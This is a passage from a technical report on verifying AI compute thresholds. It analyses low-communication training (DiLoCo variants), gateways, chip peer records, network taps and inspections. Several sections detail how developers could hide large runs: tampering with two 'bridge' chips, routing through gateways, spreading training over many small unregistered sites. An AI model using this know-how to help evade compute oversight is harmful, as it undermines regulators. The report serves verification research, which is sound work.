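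The distance between data centres adds little delay to gradient averaging. Light takes about 5.6 milliseconds to travel 700 miles through fibre, which is negligible in a ten-second step. But over that distance, the 320 exchanges in the earlier example of tensor parallelism would take at least 1.8 seconds for each piece of the batch. Developers therefore have good reason to keep whole copies of the model at each site and exchange only gradients between sites. According to Lockwood, Google did this for Gemini. It kept each copy within a group of 4,096 TPU v4 chips and trained the groups synchronously, within and across data centres. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters.

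NVIDIA sells equipment for the same purpose. Its Spectrum-XGS, announced in August 2025, adjusts congestion control to the distance between sites. insideHPC's *The AI Superfactory* (2025) quotes NVIDIA's chief executive as saying that Spectrum-XGS can link data centres "across cities, nations and continents". NVIDIA claims that Spectrum-XGS nearly doubles the performance of NCCL, its communication library. However, *Connecting Distributed Data Centers into Large AI Factories with Scale-Across Networking* (2025), a summary of an NVIDIA post, gives a test distance of only 10 km. According to NVIDIA's *NCCL Deep Dive*, NCCL can now run one job's exchanges across several data centres.

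An auditor should find synchronous training across sites fairly easy to detect, because it sends 17,280 TB a day in each direction and repeats the exchange at every step. If the network forwards packets without changing their addresses, a NIC's record would also contain the address of the NIC at the other site.

### DiLoCo's inner and outer steps

Low-communication training doesn't need such a fast link. Google researchers introduced the DiLoCo method in 2023. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a later Google team, describes the procedure:

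1. All groups start with the same weights.
2. Each group trains on its own share of the data for a set number of steps, *H*. These are the inner steps, and they work like ordinary training within the group.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the shared starting weights. The result is its outer gradient.
4. The groups average their outer gradients and use the average to update the starting weights. This is the outer step.
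5. All groups continue from the updated weights.

For *M* groups, the average in step 4 is:

Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

Here θ_start is the set of shared starting weights, and θ_m is the set of weights in group *m* after its inner steps. Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and after 500 steps it is 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at the other. The differences, 0.10 and 0.06, average 0.08. Subtracting this from the starting value would give 0.92, the same as averaging the two copies. DiLoCo also adds part of the movement from earlier outer steps, a technique called momentum, and its designers found that this produced much better models than plain averaging.

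An outer gradient has one number for each weight, so it is as large as an ordinary gradient. DiLoCo reduces traffic only by having sites exchange gradients less often. With 500 inner steps, they exchange once instead of 500 times.

### Streaming and decoupled versions

Basic DiLoCo still benefits from a fast link, because the chips wait while the sites exchange all the weights at once. Streaming DiLoCo, published in 2025, divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times while the chips continue training. If the sites in the trillion-weight example had to exchange all 2 TB within two steps, or 20 seconds, they would need 800 Gbit/s. With 25 equal fragments, they could send one 80 GB fragment every 20 steps, and sending it within the same 20 seconds would need only 32 Gbit/s.

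Google's latest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also stops the groups from waiting for one another. Each group, or learner, sends its fragments to a central program, the syncer, which combines the fragments it has received and returns the result. The syncer normally waits briefly for more learners but can proceed with only one, so a failure in one group doesn't stop the others.

This design could mislead an auditor who looks only at accelerators. The syncer runs on ordinary processors, and learners don't communicate directly except when one recovers from a long failure. Eight learners would therefore appear as eight separate groups, even if the auditor had perfect records from every accelerator. The auditor would have to include the syncer's processors in the graph to connect the groups.

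The number of learners can also change during a run. In one of the Google team's tests, four learners ran throughout and up to 12 more joined intermittently. This cut the training time by 38% without a clear loss of quality. A communication graph based on an hour when only the four permanent learners were running would miss most of the contributors.

Another variant, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, replaces the exact average with approximate averages that spread between workers. Its designers tested it on models of up to about a billion weights. Union-find should still join the workers if the records cover a long enough period.

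### Model size and quality so far

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used its method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, using 2 to 5 Gbit/s of long-distance bandwidth. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation of eight data centres, the method reduced the required bandwidth from 198 to 0.84 Gbit/s.

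The models were about as good as conventionally trained ones, with an average benchmark score of 64.1% compared with 64.4%. Individual scores differed more after the Google team further trained models with five billion weights. The Decoupled DiLoCo model scored 18.6% on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, compared with 21.4% for the conventionally trained model, but 35.4% compared with 23.8% on GSM8K, a mathematics test. Differences this large in both directions suggest that a single test is weak evidence of how well the method works.

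As of May 2026, the largest published run based on DiLoCo was Covenant-72B, according to Robi Rahman of MIRI in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. The model has 72.7 billion weights and took 4.8 × 10^23 operations to train. Its developers compressed the data they exchanged by a factor of 146 with negligible loss of quality, and the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing. The run used about 1/200 of the 10^26 operations in the US order, so any claim about a trillion-weight model is still an extrapolation.

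### The traffic of a trillion-weight model

If the two sites in the example synchronise every 500 steps, they exchange 2 TB every 5,000 seconds. The average rate in each direction is:

16 Tbit / 5,000 s = 3.2 Gbit/s

That adds up to about 35 TB a day. The table also includes the 24-step interval that Google's team used, and a 50-fold compression, about a third of the factor reported for Covenant-72B. The last column assumes that each site has 15,000 chips (half of the earlier 30,000-chip run) sharing the traffic equally.

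| Synchronisation | Average rate each way | Data per day each way | Each chip's share per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1.6 Tbit/s | 17,280 TB | 1,152 GB |
| Every 24 steps | 67 Gbit/s | 720 TB | 48 GB |
| Every 500 steps | 3.2 Gbit/s | 35 TB | 2.3 GB |
| Every 500 steps, compressed 50 times | 0.064 Gbit/s | 0.7 TB | 0.05 GB |

A 10 Gbit/s line could carry the uncompressed 500-step traffic. An exchange would start every 83 minutes and take about 27 minutes. Executive Order 14110 counted only links of over 100 Gbit/s, so this line would not have joined the sites into one cluster.

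A running total of bytes would still include the traffic, however slow the line. Over 98 days, each site would send the other about 3,400 TB. But the auditor would have to add up the traffic between the two groups, because each chip's share would be only 2.3 gigabytes a day, below the earlier threshold of ten gigabytes a day for a pair of chips. Even the synchronous run would be below the other threshold, one gigabyte a minute, if each chip exchanged its share with a single partner.

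### Would 35 terabytes a day stand out?

At a large site, 35 TB a day, or about 3.2 Gbit/s, could easily be ordinary traffic. Microsoft's *Azure networking updates on security, reliability, and high availability* lists the capacity of the company's long-distance network as more than 4 million Gbit/s. Individual customers can also send more than 3.2 Gbit/s, since Microsoft offers an encrypted connection for branch offices and remote sites that carries up to 5 Gbit/s per tunnel and 20 Gbit/s per gateway.

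Normal AI work can produce similar amounts of traffic between sites:

- If 15,000 GPUs each handled 10,000 tokens of users' text per second, at two bytes per token, the text would take up 2.4 Gbit/s.
- A full saved copy of a trillion-weight model, including the values needed to resume training, is about 16 TB. Two backups a day to another site would total 32 TB.
- In the Moonshot case study, the prefill cluster would send an average of 13 Gbit/s of cache data to the cluster that generates answers. NVIDIA's *How to Connect Distributed Data Centers Into Large AI Factories* also lists this kind of divided serving as a use for links between sites.

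The traffic's pattern would be more distinctive than its volume. Basic DiLoCo would send 2 TB in each direction about 17 times a day, whereas backups go mainly one way. However, Streaming DiLoCo would spread the traffic out, and a developer could also vary its timing. Sarbakysh and Moskvin could detect DiLoCo on their four GPUs because the serving traffic they compared it with was so small, but a busy data centre would have much more background traffic.

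### A run on hundreds of small sites

Rahman simulated a more difficult case, in which a developer avoids registration by using many small sites instead of two large ones. Each site has a 100 Mbit/s internet connection and no more computing power than 16 H100s, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The run can last about two years.

The simulation discounts the operations performed across several sites to the equivalent amount at a single site. Synchronising less often reduces the effective computing by 2–10%, and compression reduces it by about 1%. The largest loss usually comes from the copies of the model drifting apart between exchanges, which leaves the run with between 15% and 90% of its effective computing, depending on the model's size and the number of copies. A separate adjustment accounts for limited memory, which forces the developer to train a smaller model than is ideal for the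 amount of computing.

| Threshold (operations) | Estimated hardware cost | Efficiency before the memory adjustment | Ideal single-site run of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (MIRI's draft treaty) | $1.6 million | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 (EU AI Act) | $31 million | 37% | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 (California's SB 53) | $3.8 billion | 39% | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman concludes that distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold using sites too small to require registration. This is less alarming for the largest runs because, as the last column shows, a developer who spent $3.8 billion would get a model only as good as one from a well-designed single-site run about a fifth of the size. The estimates extrapolate a long way, because the main efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model. Rahman considers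 the overall finding robust but the exact figures above 10^26 operations very uncertain.

Internet providers would probably not find such a run by monitoring traffic. Each site would need less than 40 Mbit/s, below the upload speed of the average US household connection, and encryption would hide the contents. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists this monitoring as a possible response but warns that competent adversaries might defeat it. The paper also suggests lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters, though this would require more intrusive tracking of chips.

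Rahman instead recommends chip registers with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers, and short-notice inspections. A run on hundreds of sites needs many people to install and maintain the equipment, and any of them could report the run. Inspectors might have to visit several suspected sites at once, because a run that uses a method like Decoupled DiLoCo can continue after losing some of its sites.

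Peer records could help only if at least some of the chips kept them. If a developer combined registered chips with older ones that had no logging, the registered chips' records would include traffic to and from chips outside their group, but wouldn't show how many unregistered chips were involved.

### What a chip's record loses at the edge of a site

Data leaving a site often passes through a gateway, a router or server that connects the site's internal network to other networks. The gateway may replace internal addresses with its own, combine many connections into one encrypted tunnel, or store the data and send it later. This can hide the identity of the chip at the other site.

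Suppose chip A at the first site sends its share of an outer gradient, 133 megabytes, to chip B at the second. If both sites use such gateways, the records might contain these entries:

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Chip A | 133 MB sent to gateway 1 |
| Gateway 1 | 2 TB sent to gateway 2, including A's 133 MB |
| Gateway 2 | 2 TB received from gateway 1 |
| Chip B | 133 MB received from gateway 2 |

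Suppose a run uses 30,000 chips, split evenly between two data centres, and all traffic between the sites passes through gateways. No log entry then lists a chip from each site. If the auditor leaves the gateways out of the graph of logged connections, the run looks like two jobs with 15,000 chips each. If the auditor includes each gateway as a point in the graph, the two halves join, but so does every other job that sends data through the same gateways. Within a site, shared storage servers can join separate jobs in the same way.

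Microsoft says that developers can separate traffic for its AI WAN from traffic that stays within a site. This could make traffic crossing the site boundary easier to monitor, since an auditor could start with records from the AI WAN's connections. insideHPC reports that Spectrum-XGS includes end-to-end telemetry. But these tools serve the network's operator, and a low-communication run could use an ordinary internet connection instead.

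### Device identity across sites

One remedy is for A and B to authenticate each other directly, with the gateways forwarding only encrypted packets they can't read. A's record would then name B wherever B was. Petrie and Aarne's procedure, encrypted cluster formation, should work over long distances because its session keys don't depend on the route. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest using encrypted connections to verify a cluster's configuration. The extra delay would be small, since a signal's round trip between Atlanta and Wisconsin takes only about 11 milliseconds.

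This approach suits synchronous training, in which chips at different sites can exchange data directly through NCCL. Decoupled DiLoCo is harder to handle because its syncer must decrypt the fragments before averaging them. The syncer's processors would need their own device keys and peer records. Those records would list every learner, much as a switch that adds up gradients can identify the servers below it.

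Both sites' devices would have to appear in a shared register, or in separate registers that each side trusts. The developer could also avoid direct connections by writing outer gradients to storage and having an ordinary server send them. A's record would then list the storage server, so the auditor would still need records from whatever equipment sent the data out of the building.

### Matching records between gateways

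A second remedy leaves the gateways in place and links their records. Each gateway would record the internal device, the outside gateway, the time and the number of bytes for every connection. The auditor could then proceed as follows:

1. Add up the data that gateway 1 sent to gateway 2 in each hour, and compare it with the data that gateway 2 received from gateway 1.
2. If the totals agree, match the individual connections, using a shared connection number or a hash of the contents.
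3. Replace each matched pair of gateway entries with a line between the internal devices.

In the example, this would draw a line from A to B without joining the other jobs that used the gateways. The totals might differ slightly, as with ordinary peer records, or by more if a gateway compressed the data. If a gateway re-encrypted the data, hashes from the two sites wouldn't match, so the gateways should hash the data in the form the chips sent it.

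If the gateways kept only hourly totals, the auditor might still match groups by their traffic patterns. Suppose one group of chips sends 2 TB out of its site 17 times a day, and each time a group at the other site receives 2 TB. One match could be a coincidence, but 17 a day for weeks would be strong evidence that the two groups are connected. Streaming DiLoCo would remove the separate bursts, leaving only the daily totals to compare.

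The data could also pass through a third site. Gateway 1 would then list that site as the destination, and the auditor would need its records to trace the data further. The network taps that Cankaya and colleagues proposed could supply hashes from outside the gateways. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention that two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo, have built prototypes of network taps, but matching records between distant sites would take further work.

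### Treating each site as an island

An auditor who can't identify the chips at the other site could treat each site as a separate cluster and ask its operator to explain all traffic entering or leaving it. The operator might declare backups, model downloads and users' questions, and the auditor would check a sample. A small daily allowance would cover any unexplained traffic.

The size of the allowance matters a great deal. With 1 TB a day, the trillion-weight run could exchange uncompressed outer gradients only once every two days, or about 49 times in 98 days instead of roughly 1,700. With 50-fold compression, an exchange takes only 40 GB in each direction, so the site could send 25 a day, and the run needs only 17.

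The allowance would therefore have to be well below 0.7 TB a day. In the example of 15,000 GPUs serving users, the text alone could reach 26 TB a day, so the operator would have to explain almost all of it. The serving software's logs could help if the auditor could match the answers in them with the outgoing data.

This remedy suits sites that have little reason to exchange large amounts of data. It would be less useful for Fairwater, where the operator openly says that several sites work on one job. There, the auditor would have to count the chips at all the sites, and being told that the traffic consists of gradients wouldn't reveal that number.

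### When two companies or countries hold the records

The owner of a building, the operator of its network and the developer using its chips may be three different companies. SemiAnalysis reports that QTS, a data-centre company, built Microsoft's Fairwater site in Georgia and that the site is for OpenAI's use. Sites in different countries may also share a network. According to Converge Digest, Microsoft is building data centres in Norway and the UK with partner companies and plans to connect them to its AI WAN.

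Two parties could together exceed a threshold that neither exceeds alone. Suppose companies in two countries each supply half of the 30,000 chips in the earlier 98-day run. Each company performs about 5 × 10^25 operations, and together they just exceed the threshold of 10^26. Neither country's records contain a group of chips large enough to reach the threshold.

Either half of the record would be enough to raise suspicion, because it would show 35 TB a day moving in each direction between a group of 15,000 chips and a foreign gateway. It would not show the size of the other group, because an outer gradient for a trillion-weight model is 2 TB whether 1,000 or 15,000 chips produced it.

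An auditor in the country that hosts the syncer could use Decoupled DiLoCo's own messages to estimate the computing done at every site. Learners send the syncer a count of the tokens they have processed, which determines how much each learner counts. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a report of 8.3 trillion tokens would mean about 5 × 10^25 operations for a model with a trillion weights. However, the developer's software produces these reports, so the auditor would need other evidence to confirm them.

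The two countries wouldn't have to share their complete records. For each group that sends large amounts of data abroad, they could share only these details:

- the number of chips in the group and the operations they performed
- the foreign gateway with which the group exchanged data
- the bytes sent and received each day.

If the daily totals matched, and a hash or connection number linked the two groups, the auditor could count them as one group of 30,000 chips. Neither country would learn how the other's developer had divided the model among its chips. The countries would first have to agree on the format of the records, which devices to trust and how long to keep the data. If one deleted its records after a month, the other couldn't use them to check a 98-day run.

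Within one country, a regulator with the necessary legal powers could demand both halves from the companies, but it couldn't do so from a foreign company that has no business there. It could instead require the domestic company to prove what the traffic was, and count the run as above the threshold if the company failed. This would deter secret joint training, but it could also penalise a company whose foreign customer refused to disclose its work.

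Other national measures have similar limits. Rahman points out that one country's whistleblower programme can't easily reach insiders in another government's operation, and rates chip registers as less effective against governments than against private groups. *The Closing Window* suggests that intelligence agencies could look for hidden distributed training. They might find a foreign site, but the auditor would still need that site's records to count the chips that took part.

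## What would leave the record incomplete, and what could check it?

If a foreign owner refuses to hand over its records, the auditor at least knows something is missing. Gaps in the records from inside a declared data centre are harder to notice. Even a small gap can cause a large error, because omitting one link between two groups of chips can halve the apparent size of a cluster.

### How gaps arise

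Some chips will keep no records, because older accelerators will stay in use after manufacturers build logging into new ones. Like undeclared chips, they will appear in the logs only if they exchange data with a chip that keeps records.

Other exchanges take a route that no recorder covers. A NIC can't record NVLink traffic, for example, and no chip's log would include data that someone carries across the room on a disk. The recorder's position matters most where very many chips share one scale-up network. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, notes that one of Google's TPU pods can exceed 9,000 accelerators. Equipment that recorded only the traffic between pods could miss an entire frontier training run.

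A device may also keep false records because someone has altered its firmware or copied its key. Serial numbers on the records would reveal that the owner had deleted an entry, but not that the chip had failed to log an exchange.

### How two chips can hide half a cluster

An owner could hide a large run by falsifying the records of only a few devices, such as the compromised ones O'Gara and colleagues describe, which carry averaged gradients between groups.

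Suppose 20,000 chips train one model in two groups of 10,000, and the groups exchange gradients only through one chip in each. If neither of those two chips records the exchange, the auditor finds two separate clusters of 10,000. By tampering with 0.01% of the chips, the owner has made the cluster look half its true size. The same tampering would affect usage meters much less. If the owner hid all the work done by those two chips, the metered total of operations would fall by only 0.01%.

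A single 400 Gbit/s link can send the gradients of a 70-billion-weight model in 2.8 seconds, well within a ten-second training step. Sending the gradients of a trillion-weight model would take 40 seconds, so its developer would need several links or less frequent exchanges.

Examining chips at random for signs of tampering is a poor way to find a bridge. Examining 1,000 of the 20,000 chips would give about a 10% chance of picking at least one of the two bridge chips, and a 95% chance would require examining about 15,500. Random checks work well only when the cheating affects many chips or many records.

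The uncompromised chips around a bridge could provide better evidence of it. In the earlier run with 32 copies of a 70-billion-weight model, each chip sends about 8.5 gigabytes of gradients per step. A single bridging chip would instead have to collect 140 gigabytes from its own group and then distribute 140 gigabytes of averaged gradients, and its neighbours would record both. Sharing this traffic among more chips would make each one less conspicuous, but the owner would then have to compromise all of them.

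### Recording at both ends

The main defence against missing records is that both chips in an exchange record it. If a random 1% of chips kept no records, only 0.01% of links would have no record from either chip.

If 20,000 chips have 100 peers each and 200 of the chips keep no records, about 100 of the million links between chips would go unrecorded. The auditor would still count all 20,000 chips, because those 200 would appear in their peers' logs.

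This calculation assumes that failures are independent, but an owner who controls every chip can choose which ones fail. In the bridge example, the owner needs only two, one at each end of the same link. Even a random manufacturing defect could be enough. If it left 1% of chips open to tampering, each group of 10,000 would contain about 100 vulnerable chips, and an owner who could identify them could connect one from each group. A firmware flaw could be worse, because it may affect every chip of the same model.

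Recording traffic at both ends of a link is a stronger check when different parties control the two ends. If a developer's chips exchange data with a cloud company's, both companies would have to falsify their records to hide the exchange. Inside a single company's data centre, that company controls both ends, so the auditor needs evidence from equipment it doesn't control.

### Network taps and optical splitters

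A network tap, which copies or fingerprints the traffic on a cable, could provide that evidence. Most cables between racks are optical fibres, and the simplest tap for a fibre is a passive splitter. One common type is two strands of glass fused together so that some of the light in one leaks into the other. Cankaya emphasises in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that a splitter has no transistors or firmware, which makes it much easier to inspect than a chip. A second glass component, an optical isolator, lets light travel in only one direction, so whoever receives the copy can't send anything back along the fibre.

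A tap also identifies a link by its physical position, so an auditor who has traced the cable knows which two machines it joins, even if the operator changes a server's network address in software.

A tap that only checks peer records would only need to count the bytes on a link, and the auditor would compare the total with the logs at both ends. If the auditor observed a different random 1% of links each day, each link would have a 63% chance of being observed at least once in a 98-day run. But the auditor can only sample cables that appear on the wiring plan.

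Splitters also weaken the signal by diverting some of the light from the receiver. Cankaya lists as an open question whether the fastest links would still work reliably with a splitter. Many short links use a type of fibre for which no suitable amplifier exists, so the operator might have to replace their transceivers, the components that convert electrical signals into light.

Inside a rack such as the NVL72, the NVLink cables are copper, and no passive device can copy their signals. The switch manufacturer could modify its chips to copy a sample of the traffic to a monitoring port, or the operator could insert signal-boosting chips called retimers into the cables and copy the traffic there. Each retimer would add at least about 60 nanoseconds of delay. Cankaya expects either approach to be costly and to take at least a year before manufacturing could start.

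Taps between racks could show that 278 NVL72 racks worked together, but not how many of the 72 GPUs in each took part. An inspector who counted the GPUs in those racks could at least set an upper limit of 20,016 on the number that took part.

### Fingerprinting all traffic at the edge

A tap creates a new problem of trust. The developer may suspect that the auditor's device is stealing secrets, while the auditor may suspect that the developer has interfered with it. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed for the edge of a data centre avoids the need for any processor that both sides trust. For outgoing traffic, it works as follows:

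1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's header that the sender could use to hide a message. It also holds packets briefly, for example for 10 milliseconds, and releases them on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no message.
2. Some header fields have to be unpredictable for security reasons. To fill them, the prover and the verifier each commit to a random number, reveal it, and combine the two, so neither side controls the result.
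3. A processor that the verifier trusts hashes the contents of the packets and sends only the hashes out, over a separate fibre.
4. A splitter on that fibre gives the prover a copy. The prover computes the same hashes from its own data and can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
5. Later, the verifier can demand the data behind any hash.

The gateway helps count clusters by independently recording what one site sends to another. If the operator's own logs omitted an exchange of gradients between two sites, the gateway's hashes would still cover it, and the auditor could demand the data. The gateway's record can't show how many chips are in a data centre, because it covers none of the traffic between them.

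The text that models produce could still carry hidden data, because small rounding differences make it hard to prove that a model had to give exactly that answer. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could be hidden this way. If 200,000 GPUs each generated 2,000 tokens per second, they could leak 40 Mbit/s, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This channel is not negligible, since the compressed version of the earlier trillion-weight run across two sites needed only 64 Mbit/s in each direction.

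The estimate is a worst case because it assumes that all 200,000 GPUs are serving users, leaving none for training. Making the models' arithmetic exactly repeatable could also reduce the hidden capacity to almost nothing.

### Re-running part of the training

An auditor could also check the training for signs of a hidden link between two groups of chips. If the groups secretly share gradients, each group's weights will change in ways that its own data wouldn't produce. The auditor could take a group's weights before and after one training step, re-run the step with the data the developer declared for that group, and check whether the resulting weights match. Shavit's training transcripts would allow a similar test.

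Cankaya's working paper for MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a secure facility that could re-run training steps as well as users' requests. To reproduce a calculation exactly, the facility would need details such as the chip type, the software versions and how the developer divided the model.

The computing time needed depends on how often the groups exchange data. A ten-second step on 10,000 chips would take about 26 minutes on 64 similar chips running at the same efficiency. If the groups shared gradients at every step, one check could be enough. If they synchronised only every 500 steps, the auditor would need about 1,500 random checks for a 95% chance of including a step with an exchange, which would take the 64 chips 27 days.

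### What has been built

Cankaya and colleagues have tested their gateway only in a software simulation, which ran at about 39 Mbit/s, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre runs at 100 Gbit/s. But most of the components exist separately. Germany's main stock exchange, Deutsche Börse, uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, partly because financial regulations require such evidence. Other researchers have used a programmable switch to remove hidden messages from packet headers at 100 Gbit/s.

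Of the two groups with reported prototypes, Amodo Design has published some of its work on taps, but Ulyssean doesn't appear to have published any. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes a hashing device that sits behind a tap and receives all traffic on the link. According to Cankaya, Amodo has also compared different kinds of tap and is investigating whether splitters work at the speeds of AI networks.

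There is still a lot of engineering to do. According to the project page for *Fides*, an open-source software version of a tap that hashes packets, Amodo divided the necessary work into 17 areas and rated only four as active. The page is a second-hand source for this, and its counts add up to 18 rather than 17.

### Chip records and taps compared

Taps at the edge of a data centre would be cheap. Cankaya estimates that 200,000 GPUs serving users would produce about 600 Gbit/s of outside traffic. Equipment to tap 100 times that much traffic would cost about $885,000, roughly 0.01% of the $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. Taps on the optical links between accelerators would cost more, and could realistically capture only random samples because those links carry so much traffic.

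| | Records made by chips | Network taps |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The auditor relies on the manufacturer, the firmware and the chip's resistance to tampering | Each side relies on its own processors, and both rely on guarded cables |
| NVLink inside a rack | Possible, if the manufacturer adds a count for each peer | Not possible on copper links without the manufacturer's help |
| Cost | Little storage per chip; no estimate for the whole feature appears to exist | About 0.01% of the data centre's cost at its edge; 0.2% to 1.5% for optical links between accelerators |
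| Confidentiality | Contain only peers and byte counts, but these reveal how a job is organised | Only hashes leave the site, but the tap handles the original data |
| Readiness | No product; one to four years to change the leading chip designs | Components are on sale; the complete gateway exists only in simulation |

Chips can log traffic inside a rack, where taps can't reach, and comparing their logs with traffic from a sample of tapped links could show whether the logs are accurate. A mismatch could come from cheating, but also from a faulty cable or a software error, so the two sides would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate.

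### Can rivals trust the same chip?

Researchers disagree about whether to put these functions in chips. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, favour building privacy-preserving verification into AI hardware. O'Gara and colleagues also see chips and network equipment as promising places for it, and note that some functions might need only new firmware that uses the hardware's existing security features. A chip can prove its identity with a key and record its traffic wherever it is, so an auditor wouldn't have to guard every cable. Both groups say that protection against physical tampering needs more research, especially if the attacker might be a government.

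Cankaya's working paper recommends that researchers give much lower priority to chips that two rival states could both trust. One reason is that a manufacturer could hide a flaw almost perfectly. Researchers have created malicious circuits by changing only the impurities that control how a transistor behaves, and such a change is very hard to find even with an electron microscope. The paper also cites three decades of nuclear arms control, in which researchers tried to build electronic systems that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One review from that field found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

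Cankaya's other main reason is that new accelerators take years to develop, while an urgent agreement might need verification within weeks or months, on chips already installed.

The tap-based approach doesn't fully avoid either problem. A tap still needs a chip to turn light into bits, and Cankaya concedes that securing the supply of such chips takes years and expensive infrastructure, even if only one side has to trust them. The working paper proposes having several devices from different suppliers check one another's results. An attacker would then have to compromise all of them at once, but the auditor would also have to guard a much larger installation.

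Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who is cheating. The working paper assumes that a government and all its domestic companies, possibly including the chip's maker, are working together. In that case, a signed record from the chip proves little to the other country. A US regulator checking a US developer mainly has to worry about tampering after delivery, because the developer buys its chips from NVIDIA and can't secretly change their design. Chip records seem reasonable for that purpose, but an agreement between rival countries would need taps or some other independent check.

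Cankaya also argues that totals, such as the number of operations behind a model, aren't enough to detect covert AI development, and wants evidence that could identify each calculation. Peer records couldn't provide this evidence even if everyone trusted the chips.

### Inspections and inventories

Either method would still require inspectors on site. If an auditor relies on chip records, inspectors would have to confirm that the chips in the racks are the ones in the register and that nobody has tampered with them. They would also need to look for unregistered chips and for cables that aren't on the wiring plan.

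Taps require closer supervision, because a single cable that bypasses them could defeat the system. Cankaya's working paper calls for continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the taps' cabling, everyone who enters, and the devices they touch. Inspectors would occasionally remove splitters and other optical parts for laboratory tests. Sensors would check for radio and sound signals, which a server could use to send data without a cable, and filters would block signals on the power lines.

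It would be enough to keep these hidden signals below a few kilobits per second, which Cankaya considers much more achievable than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, sending the two-terabyte outer gradient of a trillion-weight model would take about 500 years, or ten years with 50-fold compression. A link between training groups would be useless at that speed, although a short message could still get out.

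Both methods also depend on knowing where all the chips are. The gateway can't detect an undeclared hall, and Cankaya and colleagues, like Baker and colleagues, treat undeclared chips as a separate problem. To take an inventory, inspectors would compare the number of chips the manufacturer delivered with the number they find. If an owner had received 30,000 chips and inspectors found 20,000, the owner would have to account for the other 10,000.

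The inventory would have to include broken chips too. At the earlier failure rate of 5% a year, an owner of 30,000 chips would report about 1,500 failures annually. If the owner could write off chips without handing them over or proving they were destroyed, it could falsely report working chips as broken and move up to 1,500 a year to a site where no inspector would look.
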